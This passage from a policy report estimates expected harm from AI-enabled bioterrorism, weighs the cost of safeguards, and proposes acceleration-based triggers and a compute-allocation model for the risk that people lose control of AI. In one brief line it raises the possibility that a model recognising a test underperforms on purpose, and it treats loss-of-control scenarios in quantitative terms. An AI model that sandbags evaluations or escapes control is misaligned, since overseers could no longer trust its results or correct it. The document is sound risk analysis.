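- the share of those who would also succeed outside it, where they need materials and must avoid the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the deaths in an epidemic

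He then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, access to AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In another, AI helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The table shows his inputs without AI before the arrow and with AI after it.

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would succeed outside the laboratory | Would try, per million a year |
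|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the fourth column as the share caught or stopped, but his calculations treat it as the share who succeed.)

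He puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, and the average death toll at 2.5 million, both with and without AI. With AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year.

About a third of the added risk follows directly from the 10-point rise. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI also doubles the success rate of PhDs, raises that of people without science degrees tenfold, and leads twice as many non-PhDs to try because they expect to succeed. Without these additional effects, the inputs in the table imply a yearly risk of about 0.5%.

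The evidence for the number of people is good and comes largely from statistics on degrees and wealth, but the evidence for how many would try is poor. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Plots against American presidents, which Righetti uses as a comparison, suggest 0.1. His figure is 0.03. Public records may miss many plots. Some experts told him that people in the United States try to use the poison ricin more than 30 times as often as the records show.

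Righetti estimates that of those willing to work on a virus for a month, 32% would persist for three months and 8% for a year. AI that helps only people who persist for a year would therefore add much less risk than AI that lets a novice succeed in three months.

### The range, and the mean

Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom, compared with ten times for the estimate of current cybercrime damage.

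His central figure of 14,000 is the median of his simulations. Expected harm is the mean, which is higher because the worst results lie far above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median. That gives roughly 58,000 expected deaths a year with AI and 8,000 without, so AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year, valued at over $400 billion. A regulator who applied the equal-harm rule using medians would be too lax in biology compared with domains with a narrower range of results.

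Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but much of that comes from the largest epidemics. Leaving out those that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their median estimate of yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Among the experts alone, the estimate rose from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, a sixth of the increase he found. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary of his report, gives an increase in risk from 0.1%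 to 0.6%, which is smaller than the increase in the report.

The model leaves out states and larger groups, so the total biological risk from AI could be higher. In another scenario, where AI also helps people find new dangerous viruses, Righetti's median is 52,000 expected deaths a year.

### How much risk safeguards might remove

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the median expert's answers.

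| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

As safeguards, AI developers keep model weights private and block jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's protections. Governments require by law that companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

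The safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of yearly risk, which is 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the risk that AI added. Either percentage could be used as e, the share of harm a tier removes, as long as the harm H is measured on the same basis. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million, they would prevent about 21,000.

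An AI developer can't achieve all of this alone, because it can't stop a rival from publishing an equally capable model or require DNA companies to screen orders. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical points at which to stop an attack. Oversight of DNA orders can also stop attackers who don't use AI, so governments have a reason to introduce it before any AI model reaches a capability threshold.

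The combined forecast doesn't give the marginal benefit of either measure. Suppose each measure alone would stop 60% of attacks, independently of the other. The first one adopted then prevents 60% of expected deaths, and the second prevents 60% of the remaining 40%, or another 24%. If both cost the same, the second costs 2.5 times as much per death prevented.

The panel's conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the forecasts imply a risk of about 1.5% for 2028, yet a different panel surveyed later in 2025 still put it at 0.3%. People may overestimate how much a test score will change their view of the danger.

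### What happened in the laboratory

A model can do well on a written test without helping anyone handle cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work, which it calls the largest public trial of its kind. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

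In the group with LLMs, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people completed the tasks with LLMs and five without.

Scale Labs reports the opposite result from a study of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI consistently outperformed novices with only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

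The laboratory trial rules out a large effect from those models better than a small one. A standard 95% confidence interval, calculated from these percentages, runs from about 10 points worse with LLMs to 7 points better. A 10-point improvement therefore looks unlikely, but a 5-point improvement remains possible. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success by 5 points would double the risk of an epidemic even without side effects. (His threshold concerns a complete virus protocol over three months, so the comparison is rough.)

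The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 41% on the virology test, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52%. Human experts score about 22%. But AI had already matched top virologists on this test before the trial, and novices still got no measurable help from it in the laboratory, so a higher score alone doesn't show that newer models would help novices. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

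Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 forecasters' predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted that 27% of the LLM group would succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

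The forecasters' view of the overall danger changed little. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of people with LLMs succeed, compared with 5% of those without, their estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Parry and colleagues' panel thought a 20-point improvement in the laboratory would add 0.4 percentage points of yearly risk, while Righetti thinks a 10-point improvement would add 0.9. His estimated increase is more than four times as large per point, even though he counts only epidemics started by lone attackers and the panel also counted accidents. Another trial could show whether newer models help novices, but it wouldn't settle this disagreement about how often laboratory skill leads to an epidemic.

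### Why there is no numerical threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues cite Righetti's work but decline to put a number on biological harm. There is almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks, so experts can refine their guesses but can't check them against past attacks.

The chance of a successful biological attack can be estimated, as for some cyber attacks, by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, from planning to release. Most tests of AI cover the early stages, which depend largely on knowledge. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them. Anterola and colleagues therefore argue that big gains in knowledge may make little difference to the overall chance of success.

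Improving the odds of an early stage adds relatively little risk when that stage was already likely to succeed. Raising its chance from 80% to 100% makes the whole attack only a quarter more likely to succeed. But raising it from 10% to 40% makes the attack four times as likely to succeed and quadruples the expected harm, even if hard later stages keep the overall chance low.

A usable threshold also needs a good measurement. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers a whole attack, that the industry accepts and that models haven't already mastered. The closest are Anthropic's trials, which compare the laboratory protocols people write with and without a model. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 helped slightly less. The trials were small, outsiders can't repeat them, and a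 model that recognises a test may perform worse than it could.

They describe what a threshold might look like but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates into an overall increase in the chance of success. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the simulated increases exceeded a ratio chosen in advance, such as a doubling. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages that now stop most attackers. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages.

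Righetti wants numbers to help people weigh risks and costs when they must decide anyway, while Anterola and colleagues want numbers for a minimum standard that auditors could apply to every company. An estimate with a 250-fold range can help people weigh a decision, but it is a poor basis for penalising a company.

Even a well-run trial might not detect the level of harm at which an equal-harm threshold should be triggered. Suppose a regulator adopts the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference for cyber. At $8.75 million per life, that equals 114 expected deaths a year, about 1% of the expected deaths that Righetti's 10-point rise adds. If harm is proportional to the rise in the share of capable graduates, the threshold should be triggered when that share goes from 1% to 1.1%.

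A trial with about 170 people has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, a trial would need more than 300,000 people. A developer following the equal-harm rule at this level would have to act on indirect evidence, such as written tests and expert judgement, well before a trial could confirm the danger.

### What the safeguards might cost

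Righetti recommends targeted safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and the removal of dangerous material from training data, because they preserve AI's benefits for science and medicine. He doesn't estimate their cost. The table uses invented costs, in millions of dollars a year, for the measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Only the 20% figure for extra computing has a source, which is Constantin's estimate for OpenAI's monitoring of Astra.

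| Cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that add 1% or 20% to the $40 billion developers spend on running models | 400 | 8,000 |
| 1 million or 10 million legitimate biology requests refused, at $10 each | 10 | 100 |
| Checks on 10 million DNA orders, at $1 or $20 each | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 420 | 8,300 |

If the safeguards reduce yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, each tenth of a point of reduction costs about $50 million to $980 million. The cost per expected death prevented also depends on how many people an epidemic kills.

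| Deaths in an epidemic | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $20,000 | $390,000 |
| 100,000 | $490,000 | $9.8 million |

Only the last figure exceeds the $8.75 million value of a life. At that value, preventing a dollar of harm costs between 0.2 cents and $1.12. The top of this range is about 500 times the bottom, with a factor of 20 coming from uncertainty about costs and a factor of 25 from uncertainty about deaths.

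These figures assume that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. If AI raises the risk by only the 0.4 percentage points that Parry and colleagues' panel expected after a successful trial, and safeguards still remove 89% of that increase, every cost per death is about 2.4 times as high. If AI gives no practical help, as may have been true in mid-2025, filters prevent nothing yet, though DNA checks may still stop other attackers.

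Under the equal-marginal-cost rule, safeguards should start when harm reaches k/(λe). With λ = 1 and e = 0.89, the invented costs put the trigger between 50 and 1,100 added expected deaths a year. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000. If real costs are similar to these, developers should start the safeguards long before a trial shows a 10-point rise. Anyone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would start even earlier.

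Computing makes up most of the hypothetical cost because the filter examines every request. A developer could reduce the cost, and so lower the trigger, by running a cheap check on all requests and an expensive one only on the few that look dangerous.

The table omits some costs that could be larger than those it includes. The forecast assumes that developers keep the weights of frontier models private, so researchers and companies lose the benefits of models they could run and adapt themselves. Refusals can also slow medical research. If refusals delayed treatments that would have saved 850 lives a year, those deaths would cancel the benefit of the safeguards in the case where epidemics kill 100,000 people.

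### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There don't seem to be comparable estimates of the harm AI adds through chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Older work estimates the chance of an attack without separating out AI's contribution. In a 2005 survey cited by Righetti, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. He also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models.

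Even within biology, Righetti's estimate covers only viruses that spread. He estimates that agents that don't spread would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year only if there were more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people. The main exception is anthrax produced on an industrial scale, which could kill as many people as a pandemic, but a lone attacker probably couldn't make it. A developer that used his figure for the whole CBRN domain would therefore leave out the risk from better-equipped groups that could make such weapons.

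## Autonomy and automated AI research: harm without an agreed estimate

Righetti could estimate deaths from bioterrorism because he had a scenario to divide into steps and evidence about some of those steps. The autonomy domain has no agreed scenario. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate the harm from automated AI research because nothing like it has happened before.

Faster AI progress could do harm in many ways. Criminals might get stronger models before defenders had adapted to the previous ones. Developers would have less time to understand each new model, so they would be more likely to lose control of one. A company or government with a large lead might gain too much power. The formula for misuse starts with the number of attempts in a year, so it doesn't fit dangers that don't involve an attacker.

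Tests of models don't supply the missing estimate either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that people can fully observe a loss of control only afterwards, when it may be too late to reverse. They combine behavioural tests into a score of how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The score can rank models, but it isn't a probability, so multiplying it by a number of deaths wouldn't give the expected harm.

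### When one possible outcome is extinction

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of it equals 8,000 expected deaths. At the $8.75 million per life used in the biological estimates, those deaths come to $70 billion in harm. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate of the yearly cyber harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview is slightly lower, at $67.9 billion.

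The probabilities people discuss are far higher than one in a million. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a worked example in which people have a 75% chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of very fast progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan uses that figure as a high case and 25% as a low one, though both are judgements about a scenario rather than measurements.

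If we also assume that losing control would kill everyone, an expert who believes the high figure expects 6 billion deaths, and one who believes the low figure expects 2 billion. The 4 billion difference is about 46,000 times the 87,000 deaths implied by the mean estimate for bioterrorism with AI over the same 18 months. Even a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 expects 800,000 deaths, nine times the bioterrorism figure. In a sum across all three domains, the guess about extinction would determine the total.

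It would also make the equal-harm rule impossible to apply. If every threshold triggers at $1 billion of expected harm a year, the autonomy threshold triggers when the yearly chance of extinction reaches 1 in 70 million. No test of a model could show whether its risk was above or below that level.

The equal-marginal-cost rule has a similar problem. The hypothetical autonomy tier in the earlier example had a trigger of $400 million, which corresponds to a yearly extinction chance of 1 in 175 million. The sceptic and both more worried experts would agree that a developer should already have started that tier. But the rule would then justify almost any other safeguard that worked at all, so it would do little to help the developer choose among them.

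Multiplying the value of one life by the whole population is also doubtful, as Martin and Pindyck warned. Valuing each life at a third as much would raise the trigger only from 1 in 175 million to about 1 in 58 million. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would lower it by a much larger factor.

### A trigger based on the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring how fast AI improves, starting from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's threshold is met when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

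The first step is to measure progress. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research institute Epoch AI builds from scores on many tests. The index stays useful as long as models haven't mastered all of the tests, and Epoch AI can add harder ones.

The second step is to set a baseline trend, r₀, in index points a year. It has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024 or 2018 to 2024. If the baseline rose with recent progress, a company could speed up steadily for years without ever breaking its own trend.

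The third step is to compare a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

r = (new score − old score) / (new date − old date)

The threshold is met if r is at least five times r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. A company that releases leading models more often than every three months has to compare against an older model than its previous one.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's models, taking the baseline from two models released almost a year apart.

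| Models compared | Points gained | Days between them | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Mythos Preview doesn't reach the cut-off in either comparison, and the comparison with Opus 4.6 covers too short a period to count. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, and Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart. If each score could be wrong by up to one point, the multiple of 2.7 could range from 2.1 to 3.4, still well below 5.

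The trigger lags because a model's score reflects work that researchers did before they had that model. By the time the score crosses the threshold, they may already be working faster. A company can also postpone the trigger by keeping its best model private, because outsiders usually know only release dates. Anterola and colleagues suggest that external auditors may have to look at unreleased models.

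### Twice as fast, or five times as fast

Anthropic's policy defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If more processors and better algorithms would normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling.

Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests are equivalent in one respect. Twice the normal speed for 12 months and five times the normal speed for three months both yield 12 extra months of progress. They choose the faster speed as a minimum standard because every company should be able to accept it.

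But a company that progressed at exactly twice the normal speed would never reach their cut-off, even though after five years it would be five years ahead of the old trend. A limit on total extra months of progress would cover both this company and one that briefly moved five times as fast.

This difference already matters at Anthropic. After an 11-week investigation, the outside research group METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

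Over a year, progress at 1.9 times the earlier speed adds about 11 months of progress, with a confidence interval from 6 months to almost 22. Anthropic may therefore have met its own test, while remaining far from a fivefold increase. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The post also gives Anthropic's own September estimate, a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

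Anthropic has not endorsed Cotra's reading. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. On 5 November he promised a company report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

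The baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy compares progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, while METR's estimate compares it with progress before October 2025. If AI was already helping then, the increase over progress without AI is greater than METR's 1.9 times.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measured acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace.

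A threshold based on researchers' productivity would have given another answer. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but it shows how far felt productivity can exceed the measured speed of progress.

### Why speed can't be converted into harm

The harm from faster AI progress depends on what the new models can do and how well people have prepared. Suppose a year of ordinary progress doubles cyber harm from $68 billion to $136 billion. Two years' worth of progress in one year would raise it to $272 billion, which is $136 billion more than under ordinary progress. But the same speed of AI progress could cause no extra harm if defenders also improved twice as fast.

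The extra $136 billion is cyber harm, so a developer that estimates cyber harm from the new model will already have included it. Adding it to the autonomy domain as well would count it twice. The harm that belongs only to autonomy is mostly harm from losing control, which nobody can estimate.

A cut-off of five times the old speed therefore doesn't correspond to any known number of deaths or dollars of damage. Anterola and colleagues derived it from wording that the companies had already accepted. It may be a sensible warning sign, but there is no way to tell whether it is stricter or laxer than a cyber threshold of $1 billion a year.

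### What the 2026 pauses cost

The burden on developers is easier to see in this domain, because it has started to include delays. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks and decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gan reports that Anthropic said in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace.

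A delay of a given length loses more progress when progress is faster. If a company improves 1.9 times as fast as before, a two-week pause loses almost four weeks of progress at the old speed. A pause in training postpones better models. Holding back a finished model mainly affects customers, since the developer can go on using it internally.

The marginal cost can't be calculated from the disclosures, because no company appears to have published how much risk its pause removed. A pause removes risk only if people use the time to make the system safer, for example by improving containment or repairing a fault in training. It can also reduce cyber and autonomy risks at the same time, as the shared safeguards discussed earlier can.

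Suppose a two-week pause costs $500 million. At $8.75 million per life, the pause is worth the money if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 140 million. People who take any probability of extinction seriously will easily believe that it does, but those who think the pause achieved nothing will reject it at any price. They disagree about how well the pause works, which the companies have not disclosed.

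### Dividing computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, from late 2026, attempts to model the cost of safety in this domain. An AI developer can use its processors to serve customers, to build stronger models, or to make those models safer. In the paper's starting case, 45% of computing power serves customers, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months. Over 18 months, capability rises from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts.

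The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. In each month, the danger is

[h + k × speed] × exp(−S)

h is the risk from keeping a model of a given ability in use for a month, and k is the risk from each step up in ability. S is accumulated safety knowledge, and raising it by about 0.69 halves all later risk. If H is the total risk added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

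The speed of research has two opposite effects on risk in this formula. Slower research raises the risk by leaving a developer exposed for longer at each level of ability, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next level. If safety researchers learned nothing from their work, permanently shifting computing power from capability research to safety would make a catastrophe more likely. This is another reason not to use a rate of progress as a measure of harm.

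Gan then supposes that a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and allows no more than 12 months of delay. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under the best rules he found, starting from 75%. The lost service is a share of what customers would have received during the 18 months.

| Service customers lose | Only customers give up computing power | Research may give some up too, and customers can later use what research frees | Research may give some up too, but customers can't later use it |
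|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The marginal cost of reducing risk rises steeply when only customers bear it. Each 1% of service lost removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk until the loss reaches 11.5%, about 0.65 points between 11.5% and 34.5%, and only 0.17 points beyond that.

The risk depends heavily on when the developer devotes computing power to safety. A constant safety share of 14.8% reduces service by 11.5% and leaves the risk at 57.7%. The better rule in the table devotes more than a third of computing power to safety at first and lowers that share to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and because computing power is worth less to customers while the models are still weak.

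### Where the next unit should come from

At the best allocation, the last unit of computing power is worth the same whether it goes to customers, capability research or safety research, which is the equimarginal principle again. Under any other allocation, a regulator who wants more safety research has to decide whether the next unit should come from customers or from capability research.

Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from research depends on what happens to the research processors once capability reaches its endpoint. If they can all serve customers, slowing research makes customers wait longer for them. In that case, at the allocation that loses 11.5% of service, taking computing power from customers removes 0.084 of H per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers can't use the freed processors, the figure for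 research rises to 0.111 and research becomes the better source. The two sources remove the same amount of H per unit of lost service when customers end up with 63.5% of all computing power.

Several assumptions can reverse the answer. Research should bear the burden, regardless of what customers can use, if it already takes more than 64% of computing power or if its pace responds only weakly to losing some. The answer depends even more on how quickly the value of extra service declines. If it declines faster than in the main case, the break-even point rises from 63.5% to 240%, which customers can never reach, so research should always bear the burden. If it declines more slowly, the break-even point drops to 43%, and customers should bear the burden even if they can't use the freed processors.

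Anthropic's accounts suggest that the next unit of computing should come from capability research. At most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so at least 73% went elsewhere. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

The assumed probability of catastrophe doesn't affect this choice. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the rule in which only customers pay lowers it to about 14%, and the break-even point is still 63.5%. H is about a fifth as large, so each source of computing power removes about a fifth as much danger, and their ranking doesn't change.

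That result depends on safety research working well. Gan calibrated the model to a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, or from 25% to 10% in the low case. If safety research is a tenth as productive, the break-even point falls to 38%. The model also assumes that danger ends when capability reaches its endpoint. In one test where danger continues, a rule designed for an 11.5% loss of service leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

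### Setting a threshold without an estimate

A range of expert probabilities can replace an agreed estimate when a safeguard is so cheap that everyone in the range would accept it. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so moving 1% of that spending to safety would cost about $220 million a year. A sceptic who puts the yearly chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 should accept that cost if the spending removes one part in 30,000 of the risk.

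The two sides disagree again about drastic measures. Suppose a year-long pause across the industry cost $2 trillion. To justify that cost, the sceptic would need the pause to remove 29% of the risk, while someone who believes in a 25% chance would need it to remove only about one part in 9,000. Averaging their views doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 12.5%, but the geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is 0.5%, so expected deaths differ by a factor of 25.

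A separate limit for autonomy, such as a cap on how far AI progress may exceed its previous trend, needs no agreement about extinction. It also prevents guesses about extinction from determining what a developer does about cyber and biology, as they would under a single limit on total harm. But nobody can show that the separate limit is as strict as the others in either sense, so whoever sets it has to defend it as a judgement about how much acceleration people can safely manage.

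Regulators can also limit the comparison to safeguards within the domain, and look at how much danger each removes for its cost. Gan's result on who should give up computing power is an example, and it holds across widely different estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Regulators may also lose little by not knowing exactly how productive safety research is. In ten versions of the model where safety work didn't advance capability, a rule fixed in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable rule at an 11.5% loss of service. When safety work did advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points.

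A comparison within the autonomy domain can't determine when safeguards should start, or how much money autonomy should get relative to biology and cyber. It also needs evidence of how much each safeguard reduces the danger, even if only as a percentage. A developer that pauses could supply some of this evidence by running the same containment tests before and after the pause and publishing both results.
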